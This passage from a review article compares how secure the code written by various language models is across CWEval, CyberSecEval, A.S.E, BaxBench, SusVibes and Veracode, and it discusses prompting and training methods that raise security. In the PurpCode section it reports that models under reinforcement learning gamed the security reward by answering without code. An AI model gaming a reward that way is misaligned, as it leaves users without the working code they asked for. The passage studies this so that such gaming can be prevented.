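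Human programmers make this mistake too. The vulnerability database behind GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists a 2023 advisory for Switcher Client, a program that built a regular expression from unchecked input and was open to the same kind of attack.

The newer function is better in one respect, because it can search for any date or email address as well as for a fixed word. But a model that writes more powerful code by default may also give attackers more to work with. If so, greater programming skill is part of the cause here. Santos de Moura and colleagues leave open whether the training of newer models favours such general solutions. There is a similar sign in the earlier study, where GPT's rate on inefficient regular expressions (CWE-1333) rose from zero in GPT-4o to 0.64 in GPT-4.1 and 0.75 in GPT-5.2.

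Both studies also found that the newest OpenAI models write code that reads past the end of a buffer (CWE-125) in tasks that older ones handled safely. In Cannavale and colleagues' results, GPT and Claude Sonnet each went from 0.00 to 1.00 on this weakness over four releases. They attribute this to newer models using complex pointer arithmetic in C and C++ where earlier models wrote simpler code. Integer overflow (CWE-190), where a calculation exceeds the largest number that a variable can hold, had almost disappeared from Gemini 2.5 Pro's code but is more common in Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

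### Languages and libraries

The same weakness can be common in one programming language and rare in another. Santos de Moura and colleagues looked at each weakness separately and found very large differences between languages. Cannavale and colleagues looked at the overall gap, found similar trends across CWEval's five languages, and concluded that language was not an important factor.

One of the weaknesses CWEval tests for is improper verification of a cryptographic signature (CWE-347). A website may give users a signed token as proof that they have logged in, and must check the signature whenever they present it. Across all 32 models, 73% of the working Go code and 71% of the working C code failed the security test. These programs checked the signature but did not restrict which signing algorithm the token could use. In Python only 4% failed, because the library requires the programmer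 to name an algorithm before it will read a token. The low failure rate in Python is therefore better evidence of the library's design than of the models' understanding of signatures.

Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) shows the opposite effect. The task is to load data from YAML, a text format often used for settings. CWEval's Python prompt imports an unsafe loader, and most models used it, so 80% of the working code was vulnerable. The samples that called the library's safe loading function instead, about one in five, were all secure. In JavaScript, where the library is safe by default, no working program was vulnerable.

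Models wrote more secure code in Python than in JavaScript when a program evaluates an expression a user typed. Python's standard library includes a parser that can break the expression into parts without running it. JavaScript's standard library has no such parser, so models mostly used `eval`, which runs any code it receives.

C had the highest vulnerability rate of the five languages for 27 of the 32 models. It also had the highest rate on the 15 weaknesses that CWEval tests in all five languages. Part of the reason is that secure code takes more work in C. Preventing cross-site scripting takes one function call in Python or Go, but in C the model has to write that function itself. Most C samples omitted this function and added the username directly to the page with a line such as `strcat(message, username)`.

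A safer default in a widely used library can therefore remove a weakness from the code that every model writes, without retraining. Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend that library maintainers make this change and that developers include safe functions in the code they give to a model, since models tend to use what is already there.

### Contamination and other limits

CWEval appeared in January 2025, and its tasks and secure solutions are public. Later models may have been trained on them, which would make their code look more secure than it is. As both studies point out, contamination can't explain why the newest models still fail at log injection, but this doesn't rule out contamination on the tasks where models improved.

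The results give some reason for concern about contamination. In the later study, only the OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek families start with a flagship older than the benchmark, so only in those families could contamination have begun after the first release. At k = 50 their gaps narrowed by 0.107 to 0.160, and no other family's narrowed by more than 0.085. Llama did not improve, and almost none of its releases came after the benchmark.

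Time is a more ordinary explanation, because the flagships of those three families came out over 16 to 26 months and those of the other four over 11 months or less. GPT-4.1 is also evidence against contamination, because it had already narrowed GPT's gap by 0.144 when OpenAI released it in April 2025. CWEval had appeared only three months earlier, and training data usually ends several months before a release. Contamination may have inflated the later gains, but it probably didn't produce most of GPT-4.1's.

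Results for individual weaknesses are less reliable than the averages. Peng and colleagues' 119 tasks cover 31 weaknesses, an average of fewer than four tasks each. In Cannavale and colleagues' table of weaknesses, 128 of the 144 rates are exactly 0.00 or 1.00. Llama's rate for XPath injection goes from 0.00 to 0.93, then 1.00, then back to 0.00. A change in a model's usual solution to one small function can produce a swing like that.

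Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Cannavale and colleagues give GPT-5.2's rate for path traversal as 0.18 in the text and 0.00 in the table. They report zero unsafe deserialization for eleven of their twelve models, while the later study found the weakness in most working Python code. The studies' use of different models could explain some of that gap, but it seems large. The regular-expression finding is better supported than most because the researchers read the code and found the same construct in three separate families.

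Neither study's prompts mention security, so a company that tells its coding assistant to follow security rules might see smaller gaps and a different trend. Santos de Moura and colleagues plan to repeat their comparison with the CWEval prompts that ask for secure code.

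## What code scanners, whole applications and coding agents show

The CWEval comparisons of model families use one benchmark of short functions. Other researchers have scanned code from many more models, attacked complete web applications and tested coding agents in large projects. Some results also show newer models writing more secure code, while others show no change or a decline.

### CyberSecEval

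*Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), an early study from Meta, tested seven models from Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama families and OpenAI's GPT family. It reported that the models with more coding ability suggested insecure code more often.

Their static detector has 189 rules covering 50 CWE types in eight languages. The researchers ran it on open-source code and turned the lines it flagged into tests. In an autocomplete test, the model sees the ten lines before a flagged line and continues the code. In an instruction test, another language model describes the flagged code in words, and the model under test writes a program from the description. The detector then scans the model's code.

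On average, the detector flagged 30% of the answers. Bhatt and colleagues labelled 50 answers per language by hand. They found that 96% of the detector's warnings were correct and that it caught 79% of the insecure answers. If those rates held for all the answers, the true share of insecure answers was about 0.30 × 0.96 / 0.79, or 36%.

The trend with coding ability is less reliable than the average because Bhatt and colleagues measured code quality with BLEU instead of running the code. BLEU scores how many words and short phrases two texts share, in this case each answer and the original open-source code. Models with higher BLEU scores failed the security tests more often.

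But the original code is the code that the detector had flagged, so a model gains BLEU points for repeating the flaw. One of their examples is a call to `strcpy`, a C function that copies text into a buffer without checking that it fits. The original and a safer version might look like this:

```c
strcpy(buffer, name);                         // original line, flagged
snprintf(buffer, sizeof buffer, "%s", name);  // safer, lower BLEU score
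```

A model that writes the first line does well on quality but fails the security test, while a model that writes the second passes the security test but scores lower on quality because its answer looks less like the original. This difference would produce some negative correlation between quality and security even if coding ability had no effect on security. It may not explain the whole trend, because the flagged line is only part of each answer.

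The paper's 75% pass rate for CodeLlama-34b-instruct, which it describes as the most capable coding model in the study, also fits the trend poorly. If that figure and the 30% average cover the same tests, the model did better than the average pass rate of 70%.

Bhatt and colleagues speculate that better models learn the patterns in their training data more thoroughly, including the insecure ones. That could well be true, but the detector also passes code that doesn't work, which inflates the security scores of weak models.

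Later studies have found results in both directions. Ren and colleagues found a strong negative correlation for part of CyberSecEval 2, which agrees with Meta's result. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025), Yan, Vaidya and colleagues ran eight models on three sets of Python tasks and scanned all the answers with CodeQL. The table gives the share of answers, working or not, that contained the weakness each task was about.

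| Model | SecCodePLT (1,071 tasks) | SecurityEval (121 tasks) | CyberSecEval (321 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 9.8% | 19.0% | 12.8% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 6.0% | 9.9% | 17.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.7% | 12.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 25.6% | 17.1% |

The larger CodeLlama model is more secure on the first two benchmarks and less secure on CyberSecEval. GPT-4o does worse than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on the first two and slightly better on CyberSecEval. The differences on CyberSecEval are small enough that they could be due to chance, but GPT-4o's result on SecCodePLT probably isn't.

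Yan and colleagues also list each model's score on BigCodeBench, a test of functional code, which can be compared with its security scores. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between BigCodeBench and security is 0.01 on SecCodePLT, −0.41 on SecurityEval and −0.65 on CyberSecEval. The models and the scanner are the same each time, so the choice of tasks alone can change the result from no correlation to a fairly strong negative one. Eight models are too few for any of these figures to be precise.

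CyberSecEval's instruction tests may be especially hard for good models to pass because a description of insecure code can amount to a request for it. Fifty-five of the Python tasks concern weak hash functions (CWE-328). If the description specifies a particular weak function, a model that follows instructions closely will use it and fail the test.

### Model size within a family

The *A.S.E* benchmark compared Alibaba's Qwen models of different sizes on tasks from real web projects. Comparing models within one family removes some of the differences between developers.

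Its 120 tasks come from 40 open-source projects that once had a publicly recorded vulnerability, plus 80 altered copies with renamed variables or rearranged code to make memorised answers less useful. The researchers remove the vulnerable code and ask a model to write the missing code, with related files as context. The model must return a *patch*, a list of lines to add and remove. The patch counts as usable if it applies cleanly and passes basic static checks. It counts as secure if static rules written for that vulnerability then raise fewer alerts than before. A patch that does not apply can't reduce the alerts, so it also fails on security.

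The paper reports a "clear scaling trend" in security for the Qwen3 Instruct models, from 33.57 to 48.03. But 33.57 is the score of the smallest Thinking model, which reasons before it answers. The smallest Instruct model scored 32.08. The last column of the table below divides the security score by the share of usable patches.

| Qwen3 model | Usable patches | Secure patches | Secure share of usable patches |
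|---|---|---|---|
| 4B Instruct | 49.2% | 32.1% | 65% |
| 30B Instruct | 72.9% | 45.5% | 62% |
| 235B Instruct | 82.1% | 48.0% | 59% |
| 4B Thinking | 44.4% | 33.6% | 76% |
| 30B Thinking | 56.2% | 31.9% | 57% |
| 235B Thinking | 46.9% | 24.5% | 52% |

Larger Instruct models produce a larger number of secure patches only because more of their patches are usable. Among usable patches, the secure share falls with size in both series, and also in the older Qwen2.5-Coder series, where it drops from 77% at 7 billion parameters to 48% at 32 billion. Larger models may be completing harder tasks that smaller ones fail, so this decline does not prove that size itself makes code less secure. Still, A.S.E provides no good evidence that security improves with size once the effect of programming skill is removed.

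The security score also depends heavily on whether a model can write a valid patch. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.36 out of 100 for security because only 0.36% of its patches were usable, so its score provides very little evidence about its knowledge of security.

Two Claude releases make a cleaner comparison, because they produced usable patches almost equally often: 91.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 92.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The security score fell from 46.7 to 34.8. As a share of usable patches, that is a fall from 51% to 38%, and the difference in programming skill is far too small to explain it. (The paper's text gives 43.8% as the insecure part of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's usable code, but that number fits the results better as a share of all its patches.)

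On these tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 each scored one or two points lower for security when they reasoned before answering.

### Veracode's scanner reports

Veracode's series is the longest-running survey of many models with a single scanner. It covers 80 coding tasks and more than 100 models. The average pass rate was 55% in the first report in 2025 and 56% in the July 2026 report. GPT-5.5 reached 68%.

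An almost flat average is compatible with the improvement on CWEval because the set of models changes between reports. If developers release ten flagships that pass 68% of the tasks and ten small models that pass 44%, the twenty new models average 56%. The overall figure could therefore stay the same even if every flagship were much better than its predecessor. Tracking successive releases in a fixed list of model families would be more informative than averaging all the models available at the time.

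Veracode also compares types of model:

- by size, the three groups average 53%, 51% and 51%;
- models that reason average 56%, and others 51%;
- models specialised for coding average 51%, and others 52%.

These groups can't cover the same models as the overall average of 56%, because every size group averages 53% or less. Within the groups, size and specialisation make almost no difference. Reasoning makes the largest difference, at five points, but models that reason also tend to be newer and more capable, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

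Veracode sells security tools, so it has a commercial interest in finding that AI-written code needs checking, and it judges the code with its own scanner. That is a reason to have the same tasks scored with someone else's tools, though its results may still be right.

### Whole applications

Testing code by attacking the running program avoids most of the uncertainty of scanners. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests models on writing complete backends, the parts of web applications that run on the server. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. The benchmark first checks whether each backend meets its specification and then tries real attacks on it.

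The attacks succeeded against about half of the correct applications from the eleven models. The best model's applications were both correct and secure in 35% of cases.

*AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) tested newer models on the same scenarios. The best of them, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, wrote correct applications 81% of the time and applications that were both correct and secure 60% of the time, so about a quarter of its correct applications were insecure. Some of the rise from the original study's 35% to 60% must come from an easier test, because the later one left out uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400) after many of the attacks for it turned out to be unfair. The two figures don't show how much of the rise this explains.

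The same project also had GPT-5 write new attacks for the old scenarios. These flagged more than twice as many applications as the original attacks did. A manual audit of the 71 new attacks found only one that was unsound, so most of the extra failures are probably real. In 11 of the 28 scenarios the new attacks tested for the same weaknesses more thoroughly, and in six they tested for additional ones. But they missed 164 insecure applications that the original attacks had caught, mostly because they did not check for passwords stored as plain text.

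The researchers then generated 40 new scenarios with the same method. The table shows Claude 4.5 Sonnet's results. An endpoint is one address where the application accepts requests.

| Scenarios | Average endpoints | Correct | Correct and secure | Insecure share of correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BaxBench | 1.9 | 81% | 60% | 26% |
| New, easy | 1 | 81% | 36% | 56% |
| New, medium | 3 | 84% | 40% | 52% |
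| New, hard | 5 | 83% | 25% | 70% |

The model wrote correct applications about equally often in every group, so these differences come almost entirely from security. Even the easy scenarios, with only one endpoint each, produced twice the share of insecure applications that the original benchmark did. A thorough test can double a model's measured failure rate, so any comparison between benchmarks written by different people is unreliable.

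Across all 40 new scenarios, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 36% for correct and secure applications. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored around 28%, and so did Grok 4 and Google's much newer Gemini 3 Pro.

Results from deployed software are even worse. *Vibe coding* means describing the software you want to a coding agent and accepting the result with little review. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) analysed 1,186 vulnerabilities in publicly deployed applications built this way. It found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of the applications, and rated 65.77% of the vulnerabilities critical or high in severity. The most common serious problems included injection, faulty logins and broken access control, which lets users reach data or functions that should be closed to them.

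The 91% can't be compared with a rate for single functions. If an application has 20 functions where security matters and each is insecure 11% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is insecure is 1 − 0.89<sup>20</sup>, or about 90%. A model could write insecure functions considerably less often and still leave a vulnerability in most of the applications it builds.

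### Coding agents

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it search through files, edit them, run the code and revise its work. Agents now do much of the programming that developers once did with a chatbot, and their tasks are much larger than CWEval's. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark for testing these agents. Its reference solutions average 175 lines and belong to projects that average 236,000 lines, while a typical CWEval answer is ten lines long.

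To build the benchmark, Zhao and colleagues searched open-source Python projects for changes that repaired a vulnerability. For each one, they restored the version from just before the repair, deleted the vulnerable feature and had an agent describe the feature without revealing the security problem. The agent under test has to build the feature from that description. Tests from the project check whether the feature works, and tests from the repair check whether it has the old vulnerability. The benchmark has 186 tasks covering 79 CWE types.

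One of them, from Django, asks for a function that checks a password. When an account has no usable password, the secure version still runs a dummy check so every login attempt takes about the same time. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a function that returns immediately in that case. The function gives the right answer, but an attacker can measure the response times and work out which usernames exist.

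Zhao and colleagues ran four models in each of three agent programs. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks with functional code, then the percentage with code that is both functional and secure. The last column covers only the tasks that all four models solved in a given agent program, averaged over the three programs.

| Model | Claude Code | OpenHands | SWE-agent | Secure share on shared tasks |
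|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 41.4 / 5.9 | 53.2 / 11.8 | 57.0 / 11.8 | 18.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.9 / 6.5 | 50.5 / 10.8 | 37.1 / 12.9 | 21.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 40.3 / 8.6 | 36.0 / 9.1 | 21.5 / 5.4 | 22.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9 / 3.8 | 19.9 / 8.1 | 18.3 / 6.5 | 30.4% |

SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced the most working solutions of any setting tested, but 79.3% of them were insecure. The agents did this badly even with a short, general reminder to consider security.

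These rates are higher than agents would have on everyday work, because the benchmark includes only features for which the original human code failed every security test. SusVibes therefore shows that agents often repeat human mistakes, but it can't show that they make more of them than people do.

Averaged over the three agent programs, Claude 4 Sonnet ranks first for functional code, followed by Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the last column, which covers only the tasks that every model solved, the security ranking is exactly the reverse. Because the models are compared on the same tasks, harder tasks can't explain the stronger models' lower security.

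The sample is small, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 24, 37 and 34 tasks in the three programs, which limits the number of shared tasks to at most that many in each. Gemini 3 Pro's 36.4% in SWE-agent would change by at least three points if it had secured one more task. With four models, a perfect reversal would happen by chance one time in 24.

Whether Gemini 3 Pro improved on 2.5 Pro depends on the score. The newer model wrote code that was both functional and secure on a larger share of tasks in all three agent programs. On the shared tasks, its secure share was 1.3 times as high in SWE-agent but lower in the other two programs, and the average fell from 30.4% to 21.4%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the newer model's training improved function much more than security. The numbers support that conclusion but are too uncertain to show that security got worse.

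### Which conflicts remain

The table sets these results beside the CWEval comparisons of successive releases.

| Evidence | Security check | Models compared | Measure | Result for stronger or newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues | Static detector | Seven models of 2023 | Insecure share of all answers | Less secure |
| Yan and colleagues | CodeQL | CodeLlama 7B and 34B | Insecure share of all answers | More secure on two benchmarks, less on one |
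| *A.S.E* | Static rules for each task | Qwen3 Instruct, 4B to 235B | Secure share of all patches | More secure |
| *A.S.E* | Static rules for each task | Qwen3 Instruct, 4B to 235B | Secure share of usable patches | Less secure |
| *A.S.E* | Static rules for each task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4 | Either of these shares | Less secure |
| Veracode | Its own scanner | More than 100, changing over time | Average pass rate | Almost no change |
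| Vero and colleagues; *AutoBaxBuilder* | Attacks on running applications | Best model in each study | Correct and secure share | More secure, on an easier test |
| Zhao and colleagues | Security tests | Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Functional and secure share of all tasks | More secure |
| Zhao and colleagues | Security tests | Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Secure share on shared tasks | Less secure, small sample |
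| CWEval family studies | Security tests | Successive releases from nine developers | Functionality-security gap | More secure in most families |

Several of these conflicts come from differences in measurement. The two Qwen3 results use the same patches and differ only in whether unusable ones count. The two Gemini results differ in much the same way. Meta's early finding conflicts with CWEval, but it rests on a quality score that rewards copying insecure code and a security score that passes broken code, so it is weak evidence about 2023 models and even weaker evidence about current ones.

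Gemini's results on SusVibes and CWEval are also more consistent than they first appear. Google's gap on CWEval narrowed slightly overall, but at k = 1 it widened from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro. SusVibes compares 2.5 Pro with 3 Pro, which is closely related to 3.1 Pro. Security did not improve as much as function at this step on either benchmark.

The decline from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4 is harder to explain. On A.S.E, the newer model's security fell by a quarter with almost no change in usable code, while on CWEval the gap narrowed slightly. Half of A.S.E's tasks are in PHP, a language CWEval doesn't cover, and A.S.E tests only four weaknesses. The newer model may really be worse in those areas and better elsewhere. The static rules might also score the two models' coding styles differently, and attacking the finished applications could test this.

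It is also unclear whether the gains on short functions carry over to agents. Security rose with programming ability across the nine models in CWEval's original results, but fell with it across the four models in SusVibes. An agent working in a large project may have to recognize from code in another file that a feature is security-sensitive. A model could get better at handling a dangerous operation that is visible in a short function without getting better at this.

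SusVibes can't settle this yet because it didn't test any of OpenAI's models, which improved the most on CWEval. Neither SusVibes nor the later BaxBench results include a model released in 2026. A useful next test would be to run GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the same agent program on SusVibes and compare them on the tasks all three solve.

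## Whether models can write secure code but do not

Comparing two models can't show whether the less secure one is unable to write secure code or is able to but doesn't, because models differ both in ability and in how much of it they use. A better experiment takes one model and changes its prompt, its training or the context of the request. If the model then writes secure code, it may already have had the ability, which Chen and colleagues' definition of misalignment requires. If it still fails when told what the flaw is and asked to fix it, it more likely lacks the ability.

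### General reminders

The simplest change is to add an instruction to write secure code. In *SPARK*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this on CWEval with six open-weight models from Alibaba and Google, drawing ten samples per task. Each table cell gives func@10, then func-sec@10, as percentages. The last column is for a more specific kind of prompt, described below.

| Model | Standard prompt | General reminder | Task-specific guidance |
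|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.2 / 30.3 | 58.0 / 30.3 | 59.7 / 42.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.0 / 43.7 | 80.7 / 57.1 | 77.3 / 65.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.6 / 39.5 | 76.5 / 48.7 | 72.3 / 59.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 86.6 / 52.9 | 85.7 / 68.9 | 85.7 / 78.2 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 93.3 / 71.4 | 93.3 / 87.4 | 91.6 / 89.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.9 / 60.5 | 90.8 / 79.0 | 86.6 / 82.4 |
| Average | 81.1 / 49.7 | 80.8 / 61.9 | 78.9 / 69.6 |

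On average, the reminder raised func-sec@10 by 12 points and lowered func@10 by only 0.3. It doesn't mention which weakness to avoid or how to avoid it, so that knowledge must have come from the models. This is strong evidence that they could already write secure code more often than they did without the reminder.

The benefit of a security reminder depends heavily on the model. Qwen3.6 27B found a secure working solution to 19 more of the 119 tasks and lost no functional ones. Gemma 3 4B gained nothing in security, and its func@10 fell by four points. Small models apparently have less unused security knowledge for a reminder to bring out.

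Luck probably doesn't explain the gains, because with the standard prompt the models produced no secure working programs in ten attempts on the additional tasks. Still, Harding and Sharadin require a capability to be reliable, and one success in ten attempts with the reminder is not. Xu and colleagues don't report the scores for single attempts.

Reminders help much less with larger programs. On BaxBench, where models write complete web backends, the same reminder raised Gemma 4 31B's share of applications that were both correct and secure from 33.8% to 37.3%, while the share that were correct, whether or not they were secure, fell from 65.9% to 64.6%. These results are from single attempts, so they aren't directly comparable with the CWEval scores, but they are consistent with the coding agents' poor results on SusVibes, where the prompt also included a reminder.

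Xu and colleagues also tested six commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with optional reasoning switched off. For this they used CyberNative, a dataset of coding requests that each come with a secure and an insecure answer. The score is the *safe-code rate*, the share of answers that a small classifier model judges secure. Averaging the published results over the six models gives these rates:

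| Language | Task only | General reminder | Task-specific guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 8.2% | 89.6% | 95.5% |
| Java | 39.9% | 84.2% | 93.1% |
| Python | 17.3% | 79.2% | 97.7% |

The reminder has a very large effect here, partly because some of the requests ask for an insecure method by name. One C++ task tells the model to declare a buffer of ten characters and use `strcpy` to copy a 21-character sentence into it, so a model that follows the instructions writes a buffer overflow. The reminder gives the model a reason to depart from such instructions, so the rise from 8.2% to 89.6% partly measures how the model handles conflicting requests. CWEval's tasks don't demand insecure methods, so its gains are a better guide to ordinary use.

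The safe-code rate also ignores whether the code works, although refusals and invalid answers count as unsafe.

### Naming the weakness

A general reminder leaves the model to work out what could go wrong. BRACE, a method from Xu and colleagues, identifies the likely weaknesses for it. A "selector" model, Gemma 4 31B, reads the request and names the CWE types that are likely to arise in the task. The system checks those names against MITRE's catalogue and replaces the selector's wording with the official descriptions and recommended safeguards. The model under test then receives the original request followed by this guidance. It gets no examples of secure code and no extra training.

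BRACE raised the average safe-code rate from 52.6% to 92.6% across twelve settings (the six open-weight models, each in C++ and Java). The baseline prompt already included a general reminder, so the gain measures the effect of adding specific guidance. Most of the gain came from the smaller models. The published rates imply that the four smaller models rose from about 40% to 90%, and the two largest from about 79% to 98%.

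Xu and colleagues conclude that models already have useful security knowledge and need a cue to apply it. But the guidance came from a 31-billion-parameter model and an official catalogue, so it may have given a 4-billion-parameter model knowledge it lacked. Several of their control experiments help distinguish the two explanations. The table gives average safe-code rates for the four smaller models in C++, Java and Python.

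| Help given to the model | Safe-code rate |
|---|---|
| None (first draft) | 17.8% |
| General reminder | 33.9% |
| Descriptions of randomly chosen weaknesses | 44.2% |
| The model audits its own draft, then repairs it | 54.9% |
| Names of three relevant weaknesses, nothing else | 88.0% |
| Relevant weaknesses with descriptions and safeguards | 91.2% |

Adding descriptions and safeguards to the bare vulnerability names gains only about three points. A model that writes secure code when given only the name "buffer overflow" must already have learned what a buffer overflow is and how to prevent one. So the models already had most of the knowledge needed to repair these flaws but did not use it until given the names.

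The models reached 88.0% when the selector named the flaw to expect, but 54.9% when they had to find the flaw in their own drafts. The comparison is imperfect because repairing a finished draft may be harder than writing a new program. But it suggests that the selector gave models of this size information they often couldn't work out themselves.

The selection results support the same conclusion. Xu and colleagues asked each open-weight model to name three weaknesses for every CWEval task and counted how often the list included the official one. Gemma 3 4B included it 9% of the time and often failed to answer in the required format. The four models between 8 and 27 billion parameters scored 22% to 49%, and Gemma 4 31B scored 58%, or 69% if close relatives of the official weakness count. The ability to foresee a weakness therefore seems to improve with model size, while knowing how to fix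 a named weakness seems to appear in much smaller models.

The objection about outside help mostly does not apply to Gemma 4 31B, because the model selected its own guidance and only the catalogue's wording came from elsewhere. The model's func-sec@10 on CWEval rose from 60.5% to 79.0% with a general reminder and to 82.4% with guidance based on its own predictions. This is good evidence that the model had the ability but did not use it by default.

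Specific guidance reduces functional correctness more than a reminder does. Across the six models on CWEval, func@10 fell by 2.2 points. On BaxBench, Gemma 4 31B's share of correct applications fell by 3.9 points, although the share that were both correct and secure rose by 8.4. That gain varied widely by language, with 20 points in Go and less than one in JavaScript. On HumanEval, a test of ordinary Python programming, the average barely changed.

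The classifier used to measure the safe-code rate also weakens the CyberNative results. It has only 0.6 billion parameters and was trained on the same dataset that supplies the tasks, so it may label code as safe because it resembles the dataset's secure answers. Human reviewers found 60 insecure samples among 142 generated Python samples, and the classifier missed 13 of them. The true safe-code rate is therefore probably below 92.6%, though errors of that size couldn't by themselves produce a 40-point rise.

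An earlier version of the paper also argued that the cue activated knowledge the model already had, because it moved the model's internal state towards the state associated with secure code. The later version drops this argument and claims only that the guidance changes what the models write. This claim is easier to defend, because a cue that gave the model new knowledge could also move its internal state in that direction.

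### Training at constant size

Researchers can also look for unused ability by training a model further without making it larger. Both methods below use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) add a stage called rule learning before reinforcement learning. They give a model a coding request and the security rules that apply to it, and the model reasons about the rules before it answers. If the request is to load a YAML file, for example, the model should recall that `yaml.safe_load` is safer than `yaml.load`. The researchers fine-tune the model only on answers that pass automatic checks, so that it learns to recall the rules without being given them. They then use reinforcement learning to practice this on a wider range of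 tasks. A static scanner checks security, and test cases check function on a separate set of programming problems.

Early in this work, the models learned to avoid vulnerabilities by giving answers without code. Liu and colleagues therefore give full marks on security tasks only to answers that contain secure code, and they give refusals 0.8.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, replace the scanner with a language model. Their method, SecCoderX, has three steps:

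1. A large model reads real vulnerable code and invents ordinary programming requests that would invite the same flaw. This produces 24,000 requests covering 24 CWE types.
2. An 8-billion-parameter "reward model" learns to judge whether a piece of code contains a given weakness, from labelled examples and from explanations written by GPT-4.1.
3. The coding model answers the requests and receives a reward for each answer.

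The reward has to discourage answers that are secure because they do nothing. Running tests on so many programs would be expensive, so SecCoderX compares each new answer with the one the model gave before training. In simplified notation,

$$
r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{secure}} + r_{\text{length}} + r_{\text{secure}}\, r_{\text{length}}\,(1+s) .
$$

A correctly formatted answer earns $r_{\text{format}} = 1$. $r_{\text{secure}}$ is 2 if the reward model finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. The length term is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 outside both ranges. The similarity *s* runs from 0 to 1 and compares the structure of the two programs, ignoring variable names.

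A new answer that is secure, similar in length and has *s* = 0.8 earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 7.6. An insecure answer of the same length earns 2. A secure answer that deletes most of the program, with *s* = 0.2, earns 1 + 2 − 2 + 2 × (−2) × 1.2 = −3.8. The model therefore earns the most by making a small repair to what it would have written anyway.

The table compares each model before and after training. Only the CWEval column requires code to be both secure and functional, and HumanEval+ measures ordinary programming. All figures are percentages.

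| Method and starting model | CyberSecEval, secure | CWEval, secure and functional | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PurpCode, Qwen2.5 14B | 64.9 → 76.6 | 48.0 → 52.0 (Python only) | 79.9 → 82.4 |
| SecCoderX, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.5 → 69.4 | 32.9 → 34.3 | 79.9 → 82.7 |
| SecCoderX, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 62.4 → 68.7 | 30.4 → 34.3 | 75.0 → 77.7 |
| SecCoderX, CodeLlama 7B | 64.5 → 73.6 | 19.0 → 18.1 | 26.0 → 28.3 |

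Neither method makes the model worse at ordinary programming, which is an improvement on older techniques such as SafeCoder. But the large gains are on CyberSecEval, which doesn't run the code. PurpCode gained even more on CodeLMSec, another scanner-based benchmark, where it rose from 39.6% to 98.4%. On CWEval, PurpCode gained four points. Every Python score in that comparison is a multiple of 4%, so the gain is probably one task out of 25.

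SecCoderX reports a relative gain of about 10% in code that is both secure and functional, averaged over two benchmarks. This amounts to between two and four percentage points. On CWEval alone, the combined score fell slightly for one of the three models, and the functional score fell from 60.2% to 56.1% for the 7B Qwen model and from 59.1% to 56.5% for the 3B one.

Wu and colleagues take their results as a sign that secure-coding knowledge is "already latent" in the models. This is plausible, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes writes, so the model must have written some secure programs before training could favour them. PurpCode's larger version, trained mainly on Python, also produced fewer flagged programs in C++, Java, PHP and Rust, presumably by drawing on older knowledge of those languages.

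But a model can write a secure program by chance, and thousands of scores from a reward model can teach it which of its guesses were right. PurpCode supplies knowledge even more directly, because its first stage spells out the rules. In a preliminary experiment, Liu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning without that stage, and it failed because the model could not produce good enough security reasoning on its own. A lack of ability explains this failure better than an ability the model wasn't using.

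As a comparison for BRACE, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the four smaller models on a few hundred secure answers per language. The models' average safe-code rate reached 67.8%, compared with 33.9% with a general reminder. A few hundred examples seem too few to teach secure coding from scratch, but they may be enough to teach a model which style of answer scores well on this dataset. In Java, most of the models did no better after fine-tuning than with the reminder.

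Successful training shows that a model can learn to write secure code without being made larger, but not whether it already could before training. Prompting is better evidence of that. On CWEval, a one-line reminder helped most of the models that Xu and colleagues tested more than weeks of careful engineering helped the trained models, though the comparison is only rough because the models and the number of attempts differ.

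### Repairs that fail on request

If models merely neglected security, they should do well when a user asks them to fix a specific flaw. *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) tested this on 64 real vulnerabilities in Java projects. The prompt told the model that it was a security expert, named the weakness and its CWE number, and asked for corrected code that kept the original behaviour. The model, a version of Google's Gemini Flash, wrote five patches for each vulnerability. An exploit for each flaw was then used to test whether the patches had fixed it.

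| Result | Share of 319 patches |
|---|---|
| Secure, and passes all functional tests | 24.8% |
| Passes all functional tests but still vulnerable | 10.3% |
| Still vulnerable, and fails a functional test | 51.4% |
| Does not compile | 13.2% |
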